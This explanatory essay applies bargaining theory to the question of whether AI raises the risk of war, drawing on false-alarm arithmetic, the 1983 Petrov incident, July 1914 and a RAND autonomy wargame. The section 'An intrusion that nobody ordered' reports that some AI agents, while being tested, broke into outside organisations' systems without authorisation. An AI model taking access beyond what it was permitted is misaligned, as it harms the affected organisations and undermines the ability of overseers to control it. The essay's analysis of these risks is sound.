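# Artificial Intelligence, Technological Change and the Risk of War: Speed, Ignorance and the Case for Caution

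## Why wars start and where technology enters

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software for tasks that would otherwise require human judgement, such as recognising objects in images, forecasting events or drafting plans. Armed forces already use it in combat and in support work. Political scientists, nuclear specialists and AI companies disagree about whether its spread will make war between or within states more or less likely. There is little direct evidence, so most of the arguments rest on theory, simulated crises and comparisons with earlier technologies. Assessing them depends heavily on understanding why wars start.

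War kills people and destroys property, and it ends in some settlement. Two governments that could foresee the settlement would both do better to sign it without fighting, so explanations of war usually start by asking why they don't. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) showed that under very broad conditions there is a peaceful bargain that both states would prefer to war. Many of his colleagues had held that rationally led states sometimes fight because none exists. Fearon's result means that a theory of war has to explain why leaders fail to reach such a bargain.

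### The bargaining range

Suppose two states, A and B, are dividing something worth 1 to each of them, such as a strip of territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. Whoever wins, A loses cA and B loses cB from the fighting itself, measured in the same units as the prize. On average, war is therefore worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B.

A peaceful division gives A the share x and leaves B with 1 − x. A prefers it to war if x is greater than p − cA. B prefers it if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB, which is the same as x being less than p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer any x between p − cA and p + cB to war. This bargaining range has width cA + cB, so it exists whenever fighting causes either side any loss.

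With evenly matched sides (p = 0.5) and costs of 0.1 each, war is worth 0.4 to each side. The fighting destroys the remaining 0.2. Any settlement that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 leaves both better off than war.

The width of the range does not depend on p. If A grows stronger and p rises to 0.7, the range moves to between 0.6 and 0.8. A will no longer accept an even split, because it could expect 0.6 from fighting, but B would rather concede the difference than fight. So a change in strength that has already happened and that both sides can see calls for a new settlement but gives neither side a reason to fight. Lower costs of fighting, however, narrow the range. If p is 0.5 and each side's costs are 0.02, the range runs only from 0.48 to 0.52, and a small misjudgement by either side is enough to put a proposed settlement outside it. The effect of a new technology on the risk of war therefore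 depends heavily on whether it changes p or the costs of fighting, and on whether both governments know that it has.

The result assumes that the two sides agree on p, that they can divide the prize as finely as they like, that neither enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that any deal they make will hold. War becomes possible when one of these assumptions fails.

### Why bargaining fails

Fearon concludes that essentially two mechanisms can keep rational leaders from reaching a settlement that both sides prefer to war. Patel (1999) summarizes the first as private information about resolve or capability, combined with incentives to misrepresent it, and the second as the inability of states in some circumstances to uphold a deal.

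Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not. Suppose B does not know how much war would cost A. A may be resolute, with a cost of 0.1, and refuse anything below 0.4, or reluctant, with a cost of 0.3, and settle for 0.2. B makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If B offers 0.4, either type of A accepts and B keeps 0.6. If B offers 0.2, a reluctant A accepts and B keeps 0.8, but a resolute A fights, and war is worth only 0.4 to B. The low offer gives B more on average if B thinks A is more likely to be reluctant than resolute. B then knowingly risks war, so war can start without either side miscalculating.

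A could prevent the war by telling B its true cost of fighting, if B had reason to believe it. But a reluctant A gains 0.2 by posing as a resolute one, so B has to discount the claim even when it is true. This is why governments mobilise troops and issue public threats, which a bluffer would hesitate to do. Secret capabilities make it even harder to be believed. A state that has found a flaw in a rival's computer networks could prove its strength by revealing the flaw, but would lose that strength once the rival repaired it. Under mutual optimism, when the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than one, they may fail to see any bargaining range.

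A commitment problem arises when a deal fails because one side cannot be trusted to keep it once its power has grown. This can happen even when both sides know every number. Suppose A's chance of winning a war will rise from 0.5 to 0.8 within five years. A offers a permanent even split, which B would gladly accept. Once that chance reaches 0.8, however, war is worth 0.7 to A, so A will have good reason to demand at least that much. B will give way, because war would then be worth only 0.1 to it. B can foresee this today, while war is still worth 0.4 to it, and no court or police force can hold A to its word. If B expects to lose enough, and quickly enough, it may prefer a preventive war, fought now to avoid fighting later from a weaker position.

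Commitment problems also arise inside states, where they are often more severe. A peace agreement in a civil war usually requires the rebels to disarm, which shifts power to the government that has just promised to treat them well. Rebels who foresee this may keep fighting even when the agreement offers generous terms.

Scholars sometimes add a third cause, indivisible goods such as a holy site or a throne. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. In the same example, A and B could toss a coin for the whole prize. The toss is worth 0.5 to each, more than the 0.4 each would get from war. But the loser would hold nothing and could still get 0.4 by fighting, so it would have no reason to respect the result.

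Fearon claims only that historical examples make both mechanisms plausible. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If he is right, peaceful years are weak evidence about how a new technology affects the risk of war. For example, if AI doubled the yearly chance of war between two rivals from 1 to 2 per cent, the chance of a decade without war would fall only from about 90 to about 82 per cent, so an observer at the end of a peaceful decade could hardly tell whether the risk had doubled.

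### Misperception, private gain and accidents

Fearon deliberately limited his analysis to leaders who weigh the costs of war correctly and act for the state as a whole, but real leaders don't reliably do either.

Misperception differs from private information, which can leave even a rational leader without a relevant fact. A leader who misperceives has the fact but misreads it through fear, haste or wishful thinking. Much of the concern about AI among psychologists who study risk is about misperception. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that present-day systems could amplify the blind spots of human thinking, speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information during a crisis. Better data might not help a president who already has more than anyone can absorb.

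Leaders may also gain personally from a war that harms their country. In the model, if A's leader expects a political benefit worth 0.15 from fighting, the least that the leader will accept rises from 0.4 to 0.55, and the bargaining range shrinks to between 0.55 and 0.6. If the private benefit exceeds 0.2, the two sides' combined costs of war, no bargaining range remains.

Accidents fit the model least well. A malfunctioning drone that sinks a patrol boat kills people without any leader having chosen war. But the accident barely changes the underlying numbers, and both sides still have settlements they prefer to fighting. For it to become a war, something else must also go wrong: the injured side must mistake it for a deliberate attack, lack the time to check, or face such anger at home that backing down would hurt its leaders more than fighting would.

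### Which systems count as AI

The debate covers technologies that have little in common. Decision-support systems give human decision-makers predictions, summaries or recommendations. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard University, lists war-gaming, generating plausible strategies, forecasting equipment maintenance and planning logistics among the military uses of AI. It also says that forces have used Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems and the American company Palantir's MetaConstellation platform for precision targeting in active conflicts. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Cyber tools find flaws in computer networks, which their users may then exploit or repair.

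A decision-support system can influence whether a government goes to war, because leaders can consult it when they make that choice. A targeting tool mostly affects how forces fight after leaders have decided. Automated self-defence falls between the two, because a ship's defensive system that fires on an approaching aircraft may commit a government to a use of force that its leaders never discussed.

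Much of the recent literature concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which does not exist yet and which writers define in different ways. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection commissioned by the American research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, mostly have in mind a system that performs important tasks at or above human level, across a general range of work and with some autonomy. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* gives examples of the "wonder-weapons" that forecasters imagine such a system producing: a cyberattack that disarms an opponent completely, or sensors that reveal the location of its whole nuclear arsenal. The same text acknowledges that nobody can predict what such a weapon would look like. Arguments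 about AI and war often shift between claims that can be checked against events, such as those about Lavender, and conjecture, such as claims about a disarming cyberattack.

Of the three systems in use today, autonomous weapons mainly change the cost of fighting, decision-support systems change what leaders believe about p, and cyber tools can change p itself while staying secret. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI developer OpenAI, divides the field in a similar way, into deterrence and the projection of force, the resources behind national power, and the ability of states to understand and adapt to their surroundings. In Fearon's terms, these bear on present strength, future strength and information respectively. The analysis draws on interviews with senior national security leaders, so it is better evidence of what officials expect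 than of what AI does.

### Onset, escalation and severity

"The risk of war" can mean the chance that a war starts (onset), the chance that an existing conflict grows more violent or draws in more states (escalation), or the harm that a war does (severity). Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* covers only the possibility that AI makes onset more likely. Many other writers switch between these meanings without saying so, which matters because the same technology can increase one while reducing another.

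Suppose two rivals have a 2 per cent chance of war in any year. Nine in ten of their wars would stay small and kill 10,000 people, and one in ten would escalate and kill a million. Expected deaths are then 2,180 a year. Now suppose a new generation of precise, unmanned weapons doubles the chance of war to 4 per cent, because leaders expect smaller losses, and halves the chance of escalation to one in twenty, because fewer soldiers die in the opening clashes. Expected deaths rise to 2,380 a year, an increase of only about 9 per cent, even though war is twice as likely.

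Bargaining theory applies most directly to how wars start. It also applies to escalation, since governments keep bargaining while they fight, and at each step they compare the terms on offer with what more fighting might bring. It explains much less about how severe a war becomes, which depends on the weapons and on where people live.

### Six pathways and a disputed verdict

The most useful list of ways AI could cause a war is *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, which RAND researchers Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2025. The table below pairs RAND's summary of each pathway with the part of the bargaining problem that the pathway would disturb.

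| Pathway | How it would work | Place in the bargaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Balance-of-power shifts | Large military or economic advantages persuade leaders that they have new opportunities for aggression | p changes, and the rival may not believe it |
| Preventive wars | Leaders fear that a rival will gain such advantages and consider attacking first | p will change later: a commitment problem |
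| Lower costs of aggression | War costs fewer lives and less material | cA or cB falls and the range narrows |
| Societal destabilisation | Economic and social upheaval tempts leaders to deflect frustration abroad | Leaders gain privately from war |
| Accidental actions | AI takes unintended military action through an accident or loss of control | No decision to fight; danger through misreading |
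| Decision-making distortions | Decision-support tools give wrong or very hawkish advice | Leaders misjudge p, the costs or the rival |

Burdette and his co-authors conclude that all six scenarios are unlikely to trigger a major war directly. According to RAND, they give three reasons: leaders tend to manage crises and seldom escalate them, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions, human oversight and crisis-management mechanisms further limit the risk.

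This verdict is narrower than the title suggests, because it concerns only major wars and direct causes. It does not rule out AI making small wars more common or worsening a crisis that began over something else. The restraints also do not cover the six pathways equally. Nuclear deterrence applies to the first three, and only where the intended victim or its protector has nuclear weapons. Human oversight is a sensible guard against a malfunctioning drone but a weaker one against bad advice, because the overseer may be relying on the same software that produced it.

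Preventive war is the pathway on which the survey's optimism is hardest to accept fully. Mueller, who co-wrote the survey, distinguishes strategic reality from strategic perception in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. An AI-enabled strike that disarms a nuclear power may be technically infeasible, but a government that fears its rival is close to achieving one could still attack to prevent it. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash treat the question as serious enough to need its own framework of variables.

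Fearon has joined this debate himself and takes the calmer side on great powers. According to the editors of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear-armed states. A disarming first strike would be enormously complex and impossible to rehearse under real conditions, and the defender could respond with decoys, randomised movements, computers isolated from outside networks and other ways of delivering its nuclear weapons. He worries more about individuals and small groups acquiring biological, chemical or radiological weapons, and about campaigns of mass subversion that break down social cohesion.

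Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, in the same collection, disagree about whether speed is dangerous. Kreps sees the main danger in a long period before AGI arrives, when states cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. Her remedy is a faster and more transparent race, which might shorten that period. Brundage thinks the race itself is the danger, because it rewards companies and countries for cutting corners on safety and security. He forecasts that by 2027 AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer tasks and will have made cyber warfare and the development of biological weapons much easier. Kreps is in effect worried about private information, and her remedy works only if racing states show one another what they have. Bargaining theory gives some reason to doubt that they would, since a leading state may want to hide its methods and a lagging one may want to hide how far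 behind it is.

Opinion on nuclear war is just as divided. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) rejects the idea that AI will itself start a nuclear war soon and argues that more realistic threats get too little attention. It notes that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* set its Doomsday Clock, a symbolic estimate of how close humanity is to catastrophe, to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026, partly because of AI in nuclear decision-making. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, the clock stood at 12 minutes to midnight. The clock records a panel's judgement, so it adds no independent evidence.

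Even if AI is as likely to lower the risk of war as to raise it, the effects may not cancel out. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay on the consequences of rapid AI progress, treats a tenfold fall and a tenfold rise in nuclear risk as equally likely and finds the prospect alarming. The arithmetic supports this, because the average of one tenth and ten is about five, which would make expected risk about five times what it is now. But the result depends entirely on the choice of factors. If the essay had assumed that risk was equally likely to rise or fall by half, expected risk would not have changed. Under deep uncertainty, when people cannot agree on the probabilities, an assumption of balance can support either side of the argument.

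In the RAND survey, Burdette and his co-authors rely on leaders to manage crises, with help from institutions and human overseers. These restraints take at least hours, and often days, to work. Slovic and Lin disagree with the survey because they expect AI to make crises move faster.

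## How less time to decide can lead to war

A government under missile attack has to detect the missile, identify it, inform its leaders, choose a response and send the order before the missile lands. Suppose the missile flies for 30 minutes and every step except the choice takes 10 minutes in total. Leaders have 20 minutes to decide. If a faster missile arrives in 15 minutes and the other steps take as long as before, leaders have only 5. Halving the flight time cuts the time to decide by three quarters.

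Watson (2026) argues in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* that military advantage is shifting from explosive power to the speed of decisions, which depends more on data and networks than on munitions. Commanders who accept this have a reason to remove steps from decision-making, and the slowest step is often a person checking the AI's work.

In some kinds of combat, governments have little choice but to let machines respond on their own. Fukuda, writing for Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation in 2020, gives the example of cyber and electronic warfare, where the attacker's software acts so quickly that a defender has no time to wait for human approval. Systems that shoot down anti-tank rockets as they approach a vehicle work the same way. These responses are defensive and mostly hit the incoming weapon. The danger grows when governments extend the practice to responses that can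 kill people on the other side. The American think tank CNAS (2021) reports that Chinese scholars foresee a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans a "hyperwar", in which combat moves too fast for humans to control. Leaders might then lose control of escalation and find it harder to end a war.

### What a lost check costs

An example shows the benefit of taking time to check a warning. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that an attack is under way each time a warning system makes an assessment. Its sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 assessments made when there is no attack.

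Over ten million such occasions there would be 1,000 attacks. The sensor would detect 990 of them and give 9,999 false alarms. Of the 10,989 alarms, 990 would be genuine, so a leader who knows only that the alarm has sounded should put the chance of an attack at about 9 per cent. The chance is this low, even though the sensor is very accurate, because attacks are so rare that false alarms outnumber genuine ones.

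A second sensor of the same quality, with errors independent of the first's, would confirm 980 of the 990 genuine alarms and only 10 of the 9,999 false ones. The chance of an attack is then about 99 per cent if both sensors give an alarm and about 0.1 per cent if only the first does.

In this example, a government that retaliates after one alarm would therefore do so by mistake 9,999 times. If it waits for a second alarm, it would do so by mistake 10 times, but it would miss about 20 of the 1,000 real attacks instead of 10 and lose whatever time the second reading takes.

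All this depends on the second sensor being independent. Two warning systems built on the same AI model have learned from the same data and tend to fail on the same inputs, so an unusual cloud that causes a false alarm in one will probably cause one in the other. An enemy could also exploit this. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, point out that carefully altered data can make a neural network misidentify its input with high confidence, and that this weakness is common to networks in wide use. If the second system repeats nine in ten of the first one's false alarms, an alarm from both raises the probability that an attack is under way only from 9 to 10 per cent. Even if it repeats just one in ten, the probability rises to about 50 per cent, compared with 99 per cent if the systems were independent.

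The answer also depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. In a severe crisis leaders might put that chance at 1 in 100:

| Evidence | Prior chance 1 in 10,000 | Prior chance 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 9% | 91% |
| A second, independent sensor agrees | 99% | over 99.9% |
| A second, independent sensor stays silent | 0.1% | 9% |
| A second sensor agrees but shares nine in ten false alarms | 10% | 92% |

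In a crisis, a single alarm is already persuasive, so a leader has a respectable reason to skip the second check. But the check would still be very useful, because a silent second sensor would cut the chance of an attack from 91 to 9 per cent. Nobody knows how likely an attack really was before the alarm, and leaders estimate it from their own sense of how hostile the rival is, so the same alarm can convince one president and seem weak to another.

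### The false alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov faced this problem while in command of the bunker near Moscow that received signals from Soviet early-warning satellites. It was a bad time for an alarm because the United States was preparing to deploy new ballistic and cruise missiles in Europe, and Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner a few weeks earlier (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*).

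According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), which draws mainly on David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand*, one satellite signalled a missile launch from a base in Montana, and then four more. The alerts went automatically to the General Staff, but Petrov had to judge within about 10 minutes whether the attack was real. He decided that the alarm was false. Investigators later found that the satellite had registered sunlight reflected from cloud tops as missile launches.

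Petrov gave two reasons for judging the alarm false. He had been told in briefings that an American attack would be massive, but the monitors showed only five missiles. Soviet ground radars, which detect missiles once they rise above the horizon, showed none.

The radars were close to the independent sensor in the example, because sunlight on clouds does not affect them. But a radar cannot see a missile that is still below the horizon, so the lack of a detection in the first minutes means little. The five reported launches all came from one satellite looking at one set of clouds, and anyone who had counted them as five separate confirmations would have been nearly certain that the attack was real. Petrov's other reason came from his knowledge of how people would plan a nuclear war, which a program would have had only if its designers had thought to include it.

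He was also unusually well placed to doubt the system. He spent most of his time at work fine-tuning its software, and the Soviet Union had put the system into service before it was fully ready. This probably protected him from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Future users of AI may know far less about their tools. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that people do not normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so they cannot be certain that its assessment is correct.

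The evidence does not show that Petrov saved the world, though popular accounts often credit him with it. He could not launch missiles himself, and his report would have had to pass through other officers and political leaders before any order to fire. Soviet planners had also built their forces mainly to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards, which would have given those leaders a reason to wait. Some specialists nevertheless think that leaders with a confirmed warning and only a few minutes to decide would have ordered retaliation. The case does show that a working early-warning system can report an attack that is not happening, and that a person with 10 minutes and some independent knowledge can catch the error.

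### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Shorter decision times also change what each side expects of the other. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two governments that preferred peace could frighten each other into war. The version in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

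Schelling found that fears of a surprise attack do not feed on each other when two calculating players know the odds. Suppose peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, falling victim to one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has some known chance of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or a technical mistake. If A puts B's chance at 20 per cent, waiting is worth 0.7 to A (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5) and striking is worth 0.4 (0.8 × 0.5), so A waits. At 60 per cent, waiting is worth 0.1 and striking 0.2, so A strikes, and B, which can do the same calculation, strikes too. Striking becomes the better choice above 50 per cent. Below that level, both sides can see that neither has a reason to attack, and thinking about the other's reasoning does not give them one.

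In general, leaders switch from waiting to attacking when they put the probability of an enemy attack above 1 − h, where h is what a successful surprise attack gains and its victim loses. Faster weapons can raise h because a victim with less time to respond is easier to surprise. If h rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the switching point falls from 50 to 10 per cent. A level of suspicion that leaders once tolerated then becomes a reason for a pre-emptive attack, one launched in the belief that the other side is about to strike. Schelling noticed that a state can therefore benefit from visibly reducing its own capacity for surprise attack.

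Fear builds up gradually once each side depends on an imperfect warning system. Schelling imagines a system that can mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking aircraft. A government that grows more afraid will demand less evidence before it responds, which makes it less likely to miss an attack but more likely to start a war over a false alarm. Its rival is then in greater danger of being attacked by mistake, so it demands less evidence too.

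Whether the process stops depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose that when one side's chance of a mistaken attack rises by one percentage point, the other side's chance rises by half a point. A shock that adds 1 point to side A's chance eventually leaves A's chance about 1.3 points higher and B's about 0.7 points higher. If each side reacts by 0.9 points instead, the same shock leaves their chances about 5.3 and 4.7 points higher. If each side matches the other's increase in full, both chances keep rising until there is a war.

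Even if both sides eventually stop lowering their standards of evidence, they would be safer if both had kept demanding strong evidence. Agreeing to this would be hard, because the standard is a rule for future decisions and neither side can inspect the other's. In an AI warning system, the standard might be a single number in the software, which an operator could change in a moment.

Frightened officials need hours or days to go through such a cycle, but two automated systems responding to each other might complete it before a duty officer had finished reading the first alert. Writers on the subject call this a "flash war". CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the concern that the speed of autonomous weapons could lead to inadvertent escalation, a rise in violence that no leader intended. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green describe two ways this can happen. A state's forces may do something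 it never intended, because of a malfunction, human error or loose control. Or its leaders may act as they intended without knowing that the act crosses a line the rival takes seriously. Automation could contribute to either. However, Horowitz and colleagues also report that there is no known case of an accidental war, and that accidents have raised tensions between countries many times without leading to escalation. Those accidents happened when people had time to ask what had occurred, so they are only partly reassuring about a future in which people have less.

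### Railways and telegrams in July 1914

Writers on the danger of speed most often cite the outbreak of the First World War. By 1914 railways could carry an army of reservists to the frontier within weeks, and a state that started several days late risked meeting a complete army with half of its own. General staffs therefore planned the movement of every train in advance. Germany's plan left the least room for delay. It aimed to defeat France before Russia's slower army was ready, and it required troops to attack the Belgian fortress city of Liège within days of the order to mobilise. Germany's army therefore could not mobilise and wait at the border, as other armies could, without abandoning its plan.

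Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia by telegram on 28 July. The next day Tsar Nicholas II of Russia approved general mobilisation, but that evening he received a telegram from his cousin, the German Emperor Wilhelm II, and cancelled the order just as officers at the St Petersburg telegraph office were about to send it. He ordered a partial mobilisation against Austria-Hungary alone instead. His generals objected that this would wreck the timetable for a general mobilisation if Russia later needed one, and on 30 July he agreed to general mobilisation. Germany sent Russia an ultimatum with a 12-hour deadline on 31 July and declared war on 1 August. That same day Wilhelm, who wrongly believed that Britain might keep France out of the war, told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men.

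The British historian A. J. P. Taylor argued in *War by Timetable* (1969) that railway schedules imposed the First World War on statesmen who were only trying to deter one another. Stephen Kern, in *The Culture of Time and Space* (1983), put much of the blame on the telegraph, which brought messages and deadlines faster than diplomats could cope with them.

Other historians deny that the timetables forced leaders to act. Marc Trachtenberg, in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990), argued that political leaders understood that general mobilisation would mean war with Germany. He thought the Russians ordered it because they had already concluded that war was almost unavoidable. The German historian Fritz Fischer held that leaders in Berlin had knowingly courted a European war. Even Moltke's reply is open to doubt. After the war General Hermann von Staabs, who had run the German army's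 railway section, published calculations meant to show that he could have sent four of the seven armies east by the middle of August. He was defending his department's reputation, but he knew the railways better than Moltke did.

The sceptics make the stronger case about why the war happened. Berlin promised Austria-Hungary its support in early July, more than three weeks before anyone mobilised against a great power, and did not rush that decision. Timetables mattered more in the last three days, when they made each day of waiting look damaging and gave generals a technical objection that their monarchs could not easily answer.

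In 1914 the telegraph carried ultimatums, but it also let Kaiser Wilhelm reach Tsar Nicholas within hours and stop the Russian mobilisation for a day, which no courier could have done. The pause was possible because officers in a telegraph office still had to send the order. If mobilisation had begun automatically when the tsar approved it, it would already have been under way when Wilhelm's message arrived.

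### RAND's wargame with autonomous systems

No two great powers have yet fought with autonomous systems on both sides. Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues at RAND ran a wargame on how such systems might affect escalation and published the results in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The game set China against the United States and its allies, including Japan, in a future East Asia where both sides had widely deployed autonomous systems. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their machines, and some changed the level to signal resolve.

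In Fukuda's account of the game, the American side began with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI decision-support system. Japan and the United States then held exercises around the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences fully autonomous, and China only watched. On its AI's instructions, China sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American players could see no point in this, and it failed. China then turned to submarine warfare and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their unmanned aircraft. The allies responded by sinking a manned Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China launched a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets, which withdrew out of range, and the game ended with the Americans considering strikes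 on Chinese carriers.

RAND's summary states that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Fukuda's account puts more weight on other causes. The Americans could not tell what the one-ship blockade meant, and the Chinese players seem to have regarded attacks on unmanned craft as low-risk because nobody was aboard. More time might have helped the Americans interpret the blockade, but it would not obviously have changed how the Chinese players judged the risk. So the game is better evidence that autonomous systems can confuse an opponent than that speed alone causes escalation.

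The game also showed why a government might delegate decisions to machines despite the danger. Wong's team judged escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting. Japan and the United States operated roughly this way. China did the reverse, with machines making many decisions and people in the line of fire. The allied approach was safer, but it left China to decide when to escalate. A commander in such a game might well conclude that his side should hand over more decisions next time.

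One game is limited evidence, because its course depended on who was playing. RAND calls the work exploratory and asks for more games with other scenarios. Wong's team did not report a matching game without autonomous systems, so nobody knows how far the same players would have escalated with ordinary ships and aircraft. Burgess Laird, a member of the team, wrote in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that what AI will mean for the future battlefield "remains opaque".

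### The official case for speed

The US government, by contrast, sees greater danger in moving too slowly. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), until recently the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy in which Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior commanders that "speed wins". He asked them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what people intend it to do. Suppliers must be able to deliver their newest models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release. A board that meets monthly can waive requirements not set in law.

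Most of this concerns the speed of adoption. A military can buy software in weeks instead of years without making decisions in a crisis any faster, and the published text does not mention nuclear warning. But some of the projects also concern the speed of decisions. One, Agent Network, will develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to executing strikes. Hegseth also wants obstacles removed in areas including testing, evaluation and certification. Without testing, a system's users would not know its false-alarm rate. If the sensor in the earlier example gave a false alarm once in 100 occasions instead of once in 1,000, the chance of attack after a single alarm would be about 1 per cent instead of 9.

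In Schelling's model, speed can also make war less likely. If a defender can detect and intercept an attack quickly, the attacker gains less from surprise, h falls, and both sides can tolerate more suspicion before either has a reason to strike. But a rival may not be able to tell defensive speed from offensive speed. The same software that helps a fleet intercept missiles may also help it find targets, and the rival has to plan for both uses.

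Faster analysis can also give leaders more time. In the example at the start of this section, the missile arrives in 15 minutes and the other steps take 10, which leaves 5 for the decision. If AI cut those other steps to 4 minutes, leaders would have 11. Horowitz and colleagues argue that automation, properly used, could give decision-makers more time by processing information and passing on orders more quickly. Hayden, Abel and colleagues (2020), at Sandia National Laboratories, make a similar case for military activity in space, where they think AI could strengthen deterrence by improving threat assessment during a crisis.

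This reply is correct but incomplete, and it shows that "speed" is too broad a word. Faster sensing and analysis give leaders more time to think, while faster weapons and automatic responses give them less. Governments may use the time that better analysis saves to launch sooner, particularly if they fear that a first strike would destroy their forces. Horowitz and colleagues expect states with that fear to find risky automation most attractive. In 2019 they also thought that cautious bureaucracies were unlikely to be early adopters of machine learning, especially in nuclear operations. The American strategy has since moved toward early adoption for ordinary military work.

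### An intrusion that nobody ordered

Short decision times are more worrying now that AI agents have intruded into computer systems without any government ordering it. These agents are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In 2026, while their developers were testing them, some entered the systems of outside organisations without authorisation.

If one of the systems had belonged to a rival state's air-defence command, the command's network staff would have seen a skilled intrusion from computers owned by an American company, perhaps one that also supplies the American armed forces. Washington would deny ordering the intrusion, but the rival would learn little from this because Washington would also deny it if it had given the order. The company's records might prove that the denial was true, but they could take days to examine, and the rival would have to believe that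 nobody had altered them.

As with the missile alarm, the rival's interpretation of the intrusion would depend on what it already feared. In a calm period, its officials could treat the intrusion as a probable accident and ask for an explanation. During a crisis, they would expect an attack to begin with an attempt to blind their air defences, so the same evidence would look like the start of one. If they had delegated the response to software, a counter-attack might start before anyone in either capital had spoken. A developer that had not yet noticed what its agents did could not tell its own government, let alone the rival, that the intrusion was a mistake.

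## How ignorance and overconfidence lead to war

Extra time would help a government in that position only if it could use the time to find out what had happened. Governments often cannot settle the larger question of who would win a war, even after studying each other for years in peacetime. In *The Causes of War* (1973), the Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that when a diplomatic crisis ends in fighting, the reason is usually that the two sides disagree about their relative power. Each then holds out for more than the other will concede.

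### When no deal can satisfy both sides

The bargaining model turns Blainey's idea into an exact condition. Let a be A's estimate of its own chance of winning, and b be B's estimate of its own. A will accept no less than a − cA, and B no less than b − cB. A settlement can satisfy both only if these demands add up to no more than 1, the whole prize. So no deal exists when

a + b − 1 > cA + cB

If the two sides agreed about the balance of power, a and b would add up to 1, and the left-hand side would be zero. The left-hand side therefore measures mutual optimism, and the right-hand side is the total cost of fighting.

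Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.7, B puts its own at 0.6, and war would cost each of them 0.1. A demands at least 0.6 and B at least 0.5, so no settlement can satisfy both, because the demands total 1.1 and there is only 1 to divide. Their estimates sum to 1.3, and the excess of 0.3 is more than the 0.2 they would save by not fighting. If B's estimate fell to 0.45, the excess would be only 0.15, and any settlement that gave A between 0.6 and 0.65 would again suit both.

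A government can block a deal even if it expects to lose. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.45 and B puts its own at 0.8, the two estimates exceed 1 by 0.25, which is too much for any settlement to satisfy both. Ignorance can also make a settlement easier to reach. If each side gives itself only a 0.4 chance, each would accept a share of 0.3, and the bargaining range is twice as wide as it would be if they agreed on the odds. In this model, conflicting estimates make war more likely only when the two sides are, on balance, too optimistic.

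### Why rational leaders might learn from each other

Some game theorists object that a rational government would notice its rival's confidence and revise its own. Fey and Ramsay illustrate the point with dice in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007). Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. They can bet on who rolled the higher number if both agree and each pays a small fee.

Suppose Alice rolls a 4, which beats three of Bob's possible numbers and loses to only two. Bob would not bet on a 3 or less, so if he agrees to play, he must have at least a 4, and Alice can at best tie. Alice should therefore refuse, and Bob should also refuse if he has a 4. If both bet only on a 5 or a 6, a 5 can at best tie, so they should not bet on a 5 either. Two players who each hold a 6 would tie and lose the fee, so neither should ever bet.

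When a government has secret reports on the quality of its army, its willingness to fight is evidence to its rival that those reports are favorable. Fey and Ramsay prove that mutual optimism cannot cause war if both governments know that war is wasteful, either can choose to settle instead, and each can plainly see that the other is ready to fight.

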